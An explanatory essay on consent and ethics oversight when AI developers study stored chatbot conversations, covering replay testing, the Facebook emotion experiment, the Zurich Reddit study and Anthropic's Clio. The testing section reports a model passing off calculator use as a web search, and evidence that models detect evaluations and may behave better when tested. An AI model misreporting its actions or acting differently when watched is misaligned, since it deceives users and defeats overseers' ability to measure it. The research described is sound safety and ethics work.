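# Consent and Oversight When AI Developers Study User Conversations for Safety Research

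## How developers use conversations, and what consent and oversight mean here

The companies that build AI chatbots store users' conversations and study them, partly for safety research. They want to know how often their models lie, give dangerous help or worsen a user's distress, and stored conversations are the most direct evidence they have. Few of these users have agreed to be studied in the way that a volunteer in a medical trial agrees. People disagree about whether such consent should be required and who should oversee the research.

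A developer here is a company that both builds a model and runs a service on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. Its production data is its record of real conversations between users and a released model. These conversations can be very private. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, the legal scholar Christakis describes hundreds of millions of people confiding symptoms, legal plans and money worries every day to systems not covered by professional secrecy.

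### Four uses of a stored chat

Developers do four different things with stored chats.

- **Training** changes the model. In OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), the company explains that it trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out. For business customers the default runs the other way.
- **Testing** uses old chats as exam questions for a model that is not yet out. The method in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) is to take a recent chat, delete the old model's reply, have the new model write one instead, and look for misbehaviour in the result.
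- **Aggregate research** is about the users and what they do with the product. Anthropic has a system called Clio for this, which, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, extracts general trends and omits private details.
- **Monitoring for abuse** looks for individual people who break the rules. OpenAI reserves the right, in OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), to monitor any content on its platforms in order to prevent fraud, crime and misuse.

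These activities overlap in practice, even though a user might accept one and object to another. Most consumer chatbots have a model-improvement setting, which controls whether the developer may use a person's chats to train or improve models. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), switching it off does not exclude chats that Anthropic flags for safety review. Anthropic will still use those for training, to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance our safety research". A chat flagged during monitoring can therefore be used for training or research. Anthropic's help page *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes the exception more narrowly, mentioning enforcement and models for its safeguards team but not safety research in general.

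OpenAI's switch also covers more than training. The company's replay tests used chats from ChatGPT users who allow their data to be used for model improvement, although replaying a chat does not by itself train anything. Users who think the setting covers only training have therefore also made a decision about testing, perhaps without knowing it. OpenAI's European policy groups improving its services, developing them and conducting research under a single purpose. Anthropic's research purpose has grown. ConductAtlas compared the company's January and July 2026 privacy policies and found that the later one adds "broader research on AI-related topics such as the societal impacts of AI". Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* omits that addition from its list of key changes.

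Some of this blurring is hard to avoid. Software that detects abuse is often itself a model that needs examples to learn from, and developers will want to train away failures they find in testing. But the controls could still be separate, and Christakis recommends one each for product analytics, safety operations and training.

### Why written tests are not enough

A written test catches only the failures that somebody thought of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes one that test-writers would probably have missed. The company's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. The researchers found that replaying real chats would have exposed this behavior before release. Test-writers also choose prompts because they are difficult or provocative. Such prompts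 help show what a model does under pressure, but they reveal little about how often an ordinary user will run into the problem.

Another problem is that models can often tell a test from real use, and may behave better when they do. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.2 was asked to sort conversations into the two kinds, it labeled real traffic as a test 5.4% of the time and traditional tests as tests almost 100% of the time. This contrast probably somewhat overstates the advantage of real traffic, since the traditional tests OpenAI gives as examples are coding benchmarks, which hardly resemble everyday chat. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real-use prompts, scoring above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the information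 is present inside the models, but not that they act on it.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) includes figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When the institute asked Claude models after the fact whether they had been in a test, the detection rate rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for its successor, Opus 4.6. But the rate at which the models raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A researcher who tracked only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the models were becoming less aware of being tested.

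Using real conversations avoids much of this, but not all of it. OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so developers still have to write tests by hand for rare and severe failures. A good scientific reason for reading someone's chats is also not the same as permission. *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety* (Whitford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's product counsel, Mengyi Xu, called the tension between product safety and privacy one of the "hardest questions that we have to grapple with on a daily basis".

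### What counts as agreeing

Informed consent is agreement to a specific use by someone who knew about it, understood it and could refuse without penalty. *RealityTest* (2026), a British government study of how people probe whether they are talking to an AI, obtained it in the standard way. Participants read a description of the study, could ask a named researcher questions before deciding, agreed in writing and were paid at least £12 an hour. The researchers also asked permission to use an anonymised version of the data in later work.

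Under opt-in, researchers use a person's conversations only after that person agrees. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT or Gemini histories that people chose to share for research through a data company that paid them. Informed consent requires opting in, but opting in may not be enough, since a person can agree to something without understanding what it involves.

Under opt-out, the use goes ahead unless the user objects. This is now the normal arrangement for training. According to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), all six of the large US developers that a Stanford team examined train on chats by default, and some offer no way to opt out. Anthropic moved Claude to opt-out that year, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. The developer cannot tell from the setting alone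 whether a user who hasn't opted out read the notice and didn't mind, or never saw it. Opting out may not hold either, since Christakis found at least two chatbots where a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down cancels the opt-out for the whole conversation, with no warning.

Notice alone is weaker still, because the developer describes the use in a document and users can refuse only by leaving the service. Anthropic's exception for flagged chats works this way. A notice informs only the users who read it, and the Stanford team had to work through 28 lengthy documents to establish what six companies do with chats. For *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026), a company's researchers studied customer transcripts under the existing user agreement, without an ethics review. The customers included elderly parents making financial decisions under emotional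 pressure. The researchers acknowledged that blanket terms of service do not amount to informed consent for publishing research.

### Removing names, and looking only at groups

Developers often answer worries about consent by saying that they protect the data, and two quite different protections go by similar descriptions.

De-identification removes names, account links and other identifying details from a text. This lowers the chance of recognising the writer, but someone who reads the remaining text may still do so. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took interviews with scientists that Anthropic had redacted and published, selected the 24 that mentioned published work, and gave them to an AI model with web search. The model traced six to specific publications, some of them single-author theses, taking about four minutes and costing under 50 cents per transcript. Anthropic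 replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary chats. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 interviews in the same collection and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. It also tested synthetic interviews built around real people with public web pages. Of those that models could identify before the names were masked, at least one model could still identify 85.3% afterwards. The 85.3% describes people who are easy to find, so 3.4% is probably the better guide to a mixed group, though even that figure comes from interviews about people's working lives. Both studies also concern text that anyone can download. When de-identified text stays inside a company, the risk depends on who works there, what leaks, and whether the company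 keeps promises such as OpenAI's not to re-identify people unless the law requires it.

In aggregate analysis, software reads the conversations and researchers see only counts and group summaries. Clio sets a minimum size for the groups it reports on, so that a summary does not describe one or two people. This protects users from curious employees better than de-identification does, but it doesn't stop the developer from using users' words. Publishing only aggregate results is a much weaker promise, though the two are easy to confuse. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* reported its results only in aggregate, yet its researchers had access to the de-identified conversations and used the raw text for annotation and checking. In human review, employees or contractors read individual conversations, and Christakis found that all five chatbots in his study allow for it.

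### Whether the information should have moved at all

Neither protection settles whether a use was appropriate. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a way to judge this, which she called contextual integrity. On her account, privacy depends on whether information is shared according to the norms of its setting, not on whether it is kept secret. Those norms cover who is passing it on, to whom, about whom, what sort of information it is and on what terms. A doctor who learns of a patient's drinking problem may tell a specialist, but telling the patient's employer would be a violation, even if the employer told no one else. Jennifer King, who led the Stanford study, gives a hypothetical example involving a chatbot. Someone asks for heart-friendly recipes, the developer's systems class the person as medically vulnerable, advertisements for medicines follow, and the inference eventually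 reaches an insurer. Most people can see what is wrong with this, whatever the privacy policy allowed. Safety research is a harder case, because there are no settled norms for talking to a chatbot. If it is like confiding in a doctor, then perhaps studying the records to make treatment safer is acceptable, provided someone independent approves. If it is more like writing in a private diary, almost any reader is an intruder. People can accept Nissenbaum's framework and still disagree about which comparison is right.

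### Who can check

Internal review means the developer's own lawyers, privacy staff or safety teams examine a project. They can see the data and act before anything happens, but they work for the company that wants the results.

In outside ethics review, people other than the researchers decide whether a study can go ahead. An ethics review board (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB) is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts, though US law requires this mainly for federally funded work. The committee that approved *RealityTest* was outside only in a limited sense, because it belonged to the same government department that ran the study. But the department had set it up specifically to review research on people, and it looked at data protection as well as ethics.

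Regulators such as data-protection authorities have the legal power to demand documents, impose fines or order a company to stop, as Italy's authority did with ChatGPT in 2023. But they usually act after the fact, and they need to know that there is something to investigate.

Independent researchers can examine a developer's claims and publish what they find, but they usually cannot see the evidence, and they cannot compel the developer to act. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that labs usually cannot share private conversations with academics or safety organisations, so the most informative data often stays with the companies that built the models. Li could test Anthropic's redaction only because the interviews were public. Li wrote to the company within a day of their release and suggested taking them down and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic clarified the dataset's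 description but had done nothing further by 8 January 2026.

The same four questions apply to any study of stored conversations:

1. What did the developer tell people, and what could they refuse?
2. Who saw the text: software only, employees, contractors, or the public?
3. Who could have stopped the study, and did they know about it in time?
4. What did the researchers learn that they could not have learned another way, for instance from written tests, public chats or paid volunteers?

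## Facebook's 2014 emotion experiment and the limits of ethics review

The argument over consent in company research became public in 2014. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) described an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. To test whether emotions spread between people through text alone, they changed how many cheerful or gloomy posts these users saw from their friends. The users did not know they were in an experiment. Kramer worked at Facebook, Hancock was at Cornell University, and Guillory was then Hancock's graduate student there.

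### One week in January 2012

The experiment ran from 11 to 18 January 2012. Facebook's News Feed, the page where people see their friends' posts, already used an algorithm to pick what to show, because friends write more than anyone can read. The researchers added a filter that hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Software counted a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. Each time a user loaded the feed, the filter dropped each post of the kind being reduced with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user's account number. The posts stayed visible on the friend's own page, and the filter did not affect private messages.

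Each experimental group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of all posts at random. The two groups needed separate controls because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% a negative one. A fair comparison for a user who lost 10% of positive posts was therefore someone who lost 4.68% of all posts, while for a user who lost 10% of negative posts it was someone who lost 2.24%.

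The researchers then looked at what the users wrote. About 155,000 people in each condition posted at least once that week, and the software counted over 122 million words. The table shows how the share of positive and negative words changed compared with the control group. The *d* in brackets is the size of the effect relative to how much people differ from one another; psychologists usually call 0.2 small.

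| What users saw | Positive words they wrote | Negative words they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts | down 0.1 percentage points (*d* = 0.02) | up 0.04 points (*d* = 0.001) |
| Fewer negative posts | up 0.06 points (*d* = 0.008) | down 0.07 points (*d* = 0.02) |

The largest of these effects was one fewer positive word in every thousand. Users who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, a more noticeable change.

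It is doubtful that the experiment measured anyone's mood, since people who read fewer cheerful words may just use fewer of them. Kramer and colleagues answered that imitation could not explain why hiding negative posts made people write more *positive* words. But this argument rests on the two smallest effects in the table, and the statistics for one of them are inconsistent. The researchers report a *t* value of 2.19 and a probability below 0.003, but in a sample this large that *t* value corresponds to a probability of about 0.03. They also argued that tiny effects matter at Facebook's scale, where even an effect size (*d*) of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

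### Consent, Cornell and the journal

The researchers addressed consent in two sentences. They wrote that software did the counting, so no researcher saw any text, and that this made the experiment consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy. Everyone accepts that policy before opening an account, and the researchers called this acceptance "informed consent for this research". By the ordinary definition it was notice at most, since nobody could refuse the experiment without giving up Facebook. Keeping researchers away from the text protects privacy, but it doesn't address the critics' main complaint, which was that Facebook had altered what people saw.

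Cornell's review board did not assess the experiment because it decided that Facebook had conducted the work for internal purposes, which put the project outside the university's programme for protecting research subjects. This reasoning is easier to accept for the data than for the design, since Kramer alone ran the experiment and analysed the results, but all three authors took credit for designing it.

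The journal's editors received the paper in October 2013, 21 months after the experiment, according to the list of sources in The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014). By then it was too late to protect the people studied, and the most the editors could do was decline to publish. Know Your Meme's *Facebook Emotional Contagion Experiment* records that after the press picked up the story, Kramer apologised on Facebook for any anxiety the paper had caused. In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, a notice that warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it. Verma explained that the journal expects authors to follow the Common Rule, the US government's rules for research on people, but that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow it when collecting the data. The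 Common Rule also did not stop the researchers from using the data afterwards. Verma defended the decision to publish, given the information the editors had, but wrote that it was still "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

### What the Common Rule covers

The Common Rule rests on the Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979. Congress had set up the commission after the Tuskegee scandal, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men's syphilis untreated so they could study it. The report has three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves, and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means keeping harm low and making sure the benefits justify it. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. The rule applies these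 principles by requiring a review board to check that researchers seek consent, that the risks are reasonable given what the study might teach, and that subjects are chosen fairly.

The current federal rule, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. It normally doesn't cover a study that a company funds itself, however risky. Where the rule applies, the review board can reject a study, demand changes, or suspend work that has caused unexpected serious harm, and university officials cannot approve what the board has refused. The board must have at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution.

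"Research" here means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company that compares two versions of a page to choose the more profitable one is probably not doing research in this sense. Facebook's experiment was arguably both a product test and research. The researchers described it as one of the tests the company continually runs on its feed, and then published it in a scientific journal.

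A living person can become a human subject under the rule in two ways. First, an investigator can obtain information about them by intervening or interacting with them, and then study it. Intervening includes manipulating a person's surroundings for research, so a filtered News Feed would presumably count. Second, an investigator can use *identifiable private information* about them, even without any contact. Information is private if people gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it won't become public, which describes most chats with an AI. It is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or could readily find out.

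The rule no longer covers stored chats once nobody can readily tell who wrote them. But the meaning of "readily" is changing, because AI models can now re-identify some redacted text, as Li showed. The rule partly accounts for this by requiring federal agencies to consult experts on re-identification and reconsider the definition at least every four years.

Even identifiable data can be exempt. Under the exemption for secondary research, which uses existing information collected for another purpose, investigators don't need consent if the information is publicly available. They also don't need it if they record the information in a form that doesn't readily reveal who the people are, never contact them and never try to re-identify them. This exemption would suit many studies of chat logs. It would not have covered Facebook's filter, which intervened in people's experience rather than reusing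 existing records. A separate exemption for brief, harmless interventions requires people to agree beforehand.

### A million chat logs

If no exemption applies, a board can still waive consent. Suppose a developer plans to search a million stored chats from a million users to learn how often its chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. The chats contain names and addresses. A federal grant pays for the study, so the Common Rule applies, and the board must find that five conditions hold before it waives consent. The third condition was added after 2012. The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026) reproduces the four earlier conditions in a question-and-answer paper and warns that boards may waive consent wrongly if they misunderstand them.

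1. **The risk is minimal.** Harm must be no likelier or worse than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. The board counts only the risk that the research adds, and the company already holds the chats. If only software reads them, the extra risk is probably low. It rises if employees then read the worst cases. The number of people matters too. If the study had a one in 100,000 chance of exposing any given user's secret, each user might reasonably shrug, but about ten of the million would be exposed. The definition does not clearly tell a board which of these figures to look at.

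2. **The research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver.** This is where the company will struggle, because it can put a question on every user's screen. Its best reply is that the people who agree will be unusual. Imagine that 10% of ordinary users say yes, but only 5% of those who received dangerous advice. The study would then find about half the true rate, and collecting more chats would not correct it. A board might accept this, but it should ask for some evidence that refusals would distort the answer. The mere expectation that many people would refuse is a poor reason not to ask them.

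3. **The researchers could not practicably use a version without identities.** Here they could. They need the question and the chatbot's answer, not the person's name, and a random code can link several chats by one user. The original plan therefore fails. If the company strips the identifying details first, the study may become exempt and need no waiver.

4. **The waiver does not harm people's rights and welfare.** Some of the million will have switched off the model-improvement setting. The rule forbids a board to waive consent for anyone who has refused "broad consent", an advance agreement to future research of a described kind. Flipping a switch in an app is probably not a refusal in that technical sense, because the company never supplied the details that a request for broad consent must contain, such as how long researchers may keep the data. A careful board would leave these users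 out anyway.

5. **People learn more afterwards, whenever appropriate.** A message to every user costs the company next to nothing, so it has little excuse. Oddly, the exemption pulls the other way, since one of its terms is that the investigator does not contact the subjects. A developer that removes names and claims the exemption may end up telling its users less than one that asks a board for a waiver.

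A board would probably approve an amended study in which software removes the names, the researchers exclude users who opted out, and everyone else gets a notice. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia tells its researchers that boards grant complete waivers most often for retrospective research, which this would be. Without the grant, however, the company could run the original version, names included, without asking any board. Cornell's decision exposed the same gap. Whether a committee reviews a study depends largely on who funds it and who conducts it, and much less on what it does to people.

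### The argument over company experiments

Critics of the Facebook study did not think the legal gap excused anyone. Science-Based Medicine's *Did Facebook and PNAS violate human research protections in an unethical experiment?* called it unethical research on people, and not very good research. Researchers covered by the Common Rule must tell subjects, among other things, that the study is research, what its purpose is, how long it will last, what its foreseeable risks are, and that they can leave without penalty. Facebook told its users none of this about the experiment.

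The researchers also did not report screening anyone out. The only requirement they mention is that a person viewed Facebook in English, so the sample may well have included people with depression. The small average effect is only partly reassuring, because a few people could still have reacted badly. The researchers also weakened their own case by citing the link between emotion and physical health as a reason their findings mattered to the public. If the effects were large enough to matter for public health, a review board had reason to consider them as a risk.

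The bioethicist Michelle Meyer led the best-known defence of the experiment, an article in *Nature*. She and her co-authors feared that the "vitriolic criticism" would deter valuable research and, as IU McKinney School of Law reported, that it "perpetuates the presumption that research is dangerous". More broadly, Meyer argues that people object to experiments on practices they would accept untested. Facebook was already deciding which posts to hide, and the sociologist Jenny Davis (2014) similarly wrote that it had never been emotionally neutral. Before the experiment, nobody knew which sort of feed was worse for people. According to one theory, friends' happy posts make readers feel lonely and inferior, in which case hiding some of them would have been kind. A company that picks a feed for everyone without testing its effects is also, in a way, experimenting on its users, but without learning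 which feed is better for them.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues later tested this with surveys, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. The director prints it on their badges, hangs it on the wall as a poster, or assigns the two at random to learn which works better. Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, people often judged the experiment inappropriate even when they thought either policy was fine for everybody. By contrast, in the six studies that Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn reported in *Critical Condition* (2020), people rated a company's experiment no worse than the worst policy it included. On that account, the public dislikes some of the policies that companies test rather than experiments as such.

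For Facebook, the second finding seems more relevant. Hiding friends' good news to see whether people become gloomier differs from moving a checklist from a badge to a poster, and many users would have objected to it as a permanent policy. Meyer's argument is stronger against anyone who would accept that policy and reject only the test. But even then it doesn't follow that the company should test in secret, since Facebook could have told the users afterwards and let them withdraw their data without spoiling the result. One could also accept Meyer's comparison and conclude that the untested practice needs oversight too.

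### The Zurich experiment

An ethics committee did review the next case, a project that researchers began at the University of Zurich. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI models to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The forum had 3.8 million users, according to Ho (2025) in the *Washington Post*. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported that the researchers posted 1,783 comments and measured success in "deltas", the marks that users award to comments that changed their minds. They found the AI three to six times as persuasive as people.

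Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A second model read users' posting histories to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the comments could appeal to them personally. The researchers falsely told this model that the users had given informed consent, according to instructions published in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. In a note to the forum's moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the ban. They also said they had checked every comment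 for harm before posting it.

The university's ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies on reducing political polarisation. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was good but not binding, and the researchers did not follow it, as Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) established. A US board under the Common Rule could have refused approval until they followed it.

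The plan may also have changed after the committee saw it. *'We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person or a program'*, published in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, reports that the experiment went beyond the values-based arguments the committee had approved. In the United States, researchers must get a board's approval before making such a change.

It then became unclear who was responsible. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* quotes the university as saying that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment. But the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, which is hard to reconcile with its having no responsibility. It initially defended the project, calling the risks minimal and the insights important. The researchers later decided not to publish,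 and the committee promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities before future experiments.

Even the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends the right to study technology companies, called the experiment unethical in a statement held in the AI Incident Database. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst was more measured in a 2025 Horizons interview, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*. Hurst would allow research without consent if the risk is low, no other method would work, the knowledge is worth it, and participants are told as soon as possible and can withdraw their data. Research inside a community also needs permission from whoever looks after it, in this case the moderators. The fake trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, but Hurst conceded that a committee member, Hurst included, might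 not have foreseen it. A single review at the start can miss such risks even when its decision is binding, and the problem is worse with AI because the researchers themselves may not know what a model will write.

The claim that no other method would work looks weaker now. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed politics with a human or an AI without knowing which. Every participant had consented, and an Oxford ethics committee had approved the work. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants consented after a warning that some information might be inaccurate, and those the AI had tried to mislead received a correction before they left. People who know they are in a study may argue differently from people on their favourite forum, so secrecy offered the Zurich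 researchers more realism, but they could have gathered evidence on whether AI persuades without it.

### Observing and intervening

The moderators of r/changemyview regularly help academics with their research. One told Retraction Watch that the difference this time was that the researchers had manipulated members "rather than simply observing data". OpenAI had also used material from the forum to test its models' persuasiveness, but it worked from a downloaded copy, so no member unknowingly argued with a machine.

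Researchers can learn a good deal by observation, even about cause and effect. Three months before the Facebook paper came out, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, including Kramer, used the weather to study the same question in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (2014). They found that rain changes the emotional tone of what people post on Facebook, and that the posts of their friends in dry cities shifted too. Rain in one city has no obvious way to affect someone in another except through what people tell each other, so the researchers could infer contagion without altering anyone's feed. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, explicitly chose observation because of the ethical concerns about the Facebook experiment, and compared what a sample of Twitter users had read with what they went on to write. Both methods need assumptions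 that a randomized experiment avoids. For instance, two friends may be upset by the same news, and researchers using only observation have to find some way to rule that out.

Observing users also raises ethical problems. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded about two million messages from 105,214 Roblox players, many of them children. They worked out the procedure with a university ethics board, never spoke to the players and removed usernames before the analysis. They found grooming and sexual messages that the company's filters had missed. This finding matters for children's safety, and a company has little reason to volunteer it, but the players had not agreed to be recorded. Many researchers don't seek review for this kind of work at all. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites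 a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. Those posts were at least public, unlike conversations with a chatbot.

A developer can observe users or intervene with them using the same logs and the same terms of service. Searching last year's chats for bad advice is observation, and under the Common Rule's definitions the users may stop being human subjects once the chats no longer contain their names or other identifying details. If the developer makes the chatbot colder towards half its users and measures how they respond, that is intervention, so those users would be human subjects even if the developer never learned who they were.

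## Anthropic's Clio: studying conversations in aggregate without asking

Anthropic's researchers use a system called Clio to study what people do with Claude on a large scale, without asking those people first or changing anything they see. They argue that this is acceptable because software turns the conversations into descriptions of large groups, and the researchers see only the descriptions. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe the method in *Clio* (2024). Anthropic's blog post announcing the system, also cited as *Clio* (2024), compared it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

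### From a conversation to a cluster

The researchers start with a sample of conversations, usually random, and a question such as what the user wants. Clio then works in four steps.

1. **Extraction.** A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers the question in at most two sentences. Other questions can produce a category, such as the language of the chat, or a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning it is.
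2. **Clustering.** A second program converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups the answers that lie close together.
3. **Description.** A larger model reads 50 answers from a cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a name and a two-sentence summary that set the cluster apart from its neighbours.
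4. **Hierarchy.** The model sorts the clusters into broader groups, so that an analyst can begin with a few dozen categories and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

Tamkin and colleagues illustrate how Clio works with an example from WildChat, a public collection of chats. One user asked, in broken English, how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. Clio summarized the question in one sentence and filed it under technical guidance on language models, then under machine learning, and finally under explaining concepts and solving problems. The researchers estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81.

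A Clio run on a million Claude chats from October 2024 found that over 10% were about web and mobile app development. Public collections contain a different mix of chats. WildChat had many requests to write prompts for an image generator, and another collection had more users testing what models would agree to do.

### The four privacy layers

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly. It includes anything that could identify a person, but also a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Four layers are meant to keep it out of the results:

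1. The instructions for the extraction model tell it to leave out names, places, phone numbers and all other proper nouns.
2. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that describes the clusters has similar instructions to omit private information.
4. Another model reads the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains something private.

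Three of the four layers depend on a language model following its instructions. The size threshold doesn't, but it only controls how many people are in a cluster, so it can't prevent the description of a 200-person cluster from repeating one member's unusual detail.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't offer a formal privacy guarantee because Clio produces rich text, so they relied on tests instead. A formal guarantee has to limit how much any single conversation can affect the published result. That limit is fairly easy to calculate for a count, but nobody knows how to calculate it for a paragraph a language model writes freely.

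### What the tests measured

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy by having Claude write 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics in 15 languages, then checking whether Clio could sort them back into those topics. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, which matter more for safety research. The researchers think that Claude's evasiveness about such subjects explains part of the drop, and that it may also have made the artificial chats worse.

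These figures show only that Clio can recognise what a chat is about. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing them to support findings about how the model behaved or how the user felt. This is a serious limit because Anthropic has also used Clio to study whether chats disempower users. The appendix adds that if researchers ask Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. Descriptions also tend to exaggerate, so ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore advises against using the clusters to make strong claims about how common a harm is.

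Privacy protections make such mistakes harder to catch because researchers can't read the chats to check whether a description fits. Anthropic discarded all answers to one question in a later study by Oxford researchers because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters.

Clio is also poorly suited to rare harms, because it looks for patterns across many chats. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, of which about 0.002% broke the company's election rules. If the percentage refers to the whole sample, about five chats broke the rules, too few for a precise estimate.

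The privacy test also used a language model as the auditor. Tamkin and colleagues prompted it to score text from 1 to 5, and counted a score of 1 or 2 as containing private information. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it gave those scores to about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions, which are all that an analyst sees. They had already tested the auditor on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details, and it classified 98% correctly.

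This is good evidence that Clio removes most private information, but weaker evidence that it removes all of it. Clio's own final filter is also a model grading descriptions on a five-point privacy scale, so whatever the filter misses, the auditor will probably miss too. The sample was also small. When they estimate costs, Tamkin and colleagues assume clusters of 100 conversations, and at that size 5,000 chats make only about 50 descriptions. Finding no leaks among 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. (Their list of experiments gives the sample as 25,000, which would lower this to about 1%.)

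Clio was built to avoid human reading, but people had to read some conversations to test it. Reviewers compared 200 summaries with the original chats and judged 96% accurate. Half of those chats came from Anthropic's list of potentially harmful ones, and the other half were a random selection from ordinary users. A hundred ordinary users' chats is a tiny number, and it is hard to see how else anyone could have checked the summaries.

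### The version that can identify people

Anthropic uses a different version of Clio to enforce its rules.

| | Research | Safety enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cluster size | Yes | No |
| Final privacy check on descriptions | Yes | No |
| Link from results to accounts | No | Yes |
| What staff can see | Group descriptions and counts | The same, plus chats flagged for breaking the rules, for a few authorised staff |

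The protections are removed because a privacy system should hide small clusters of unusual accounts, which are what an investigator wants to find. Anthropic mentions this second version at the end of its help page on Clio, after assuring readers that research use gives employees no access to raw conversations. Both statements are true, but a user who reads only the first part will misunderstand what the company can do with Clio.

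Some of the best evidence that Clio is useful comes from enforcement. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic removed. Clio also helped staff find a group of accounts using identical complex prompts for sexual role-play, and others reselling access to Claude. Before the 2024 US election, staff used Clio to look for political misuse. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, which Anthropic's rules prohibited.

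Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check the company's existing abuse detectors on 500,000 conversations. They had Claude score how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters where the detectors disagreed with those scores. The detectors wrongly flagged people asking for résumé help, programmers asking about network security, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The detectors often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in one cluster of role-play with sensitive themes. The researchers treated Claude's scores as correct, so some of the errors attributed to the detectors may have been Claude's.

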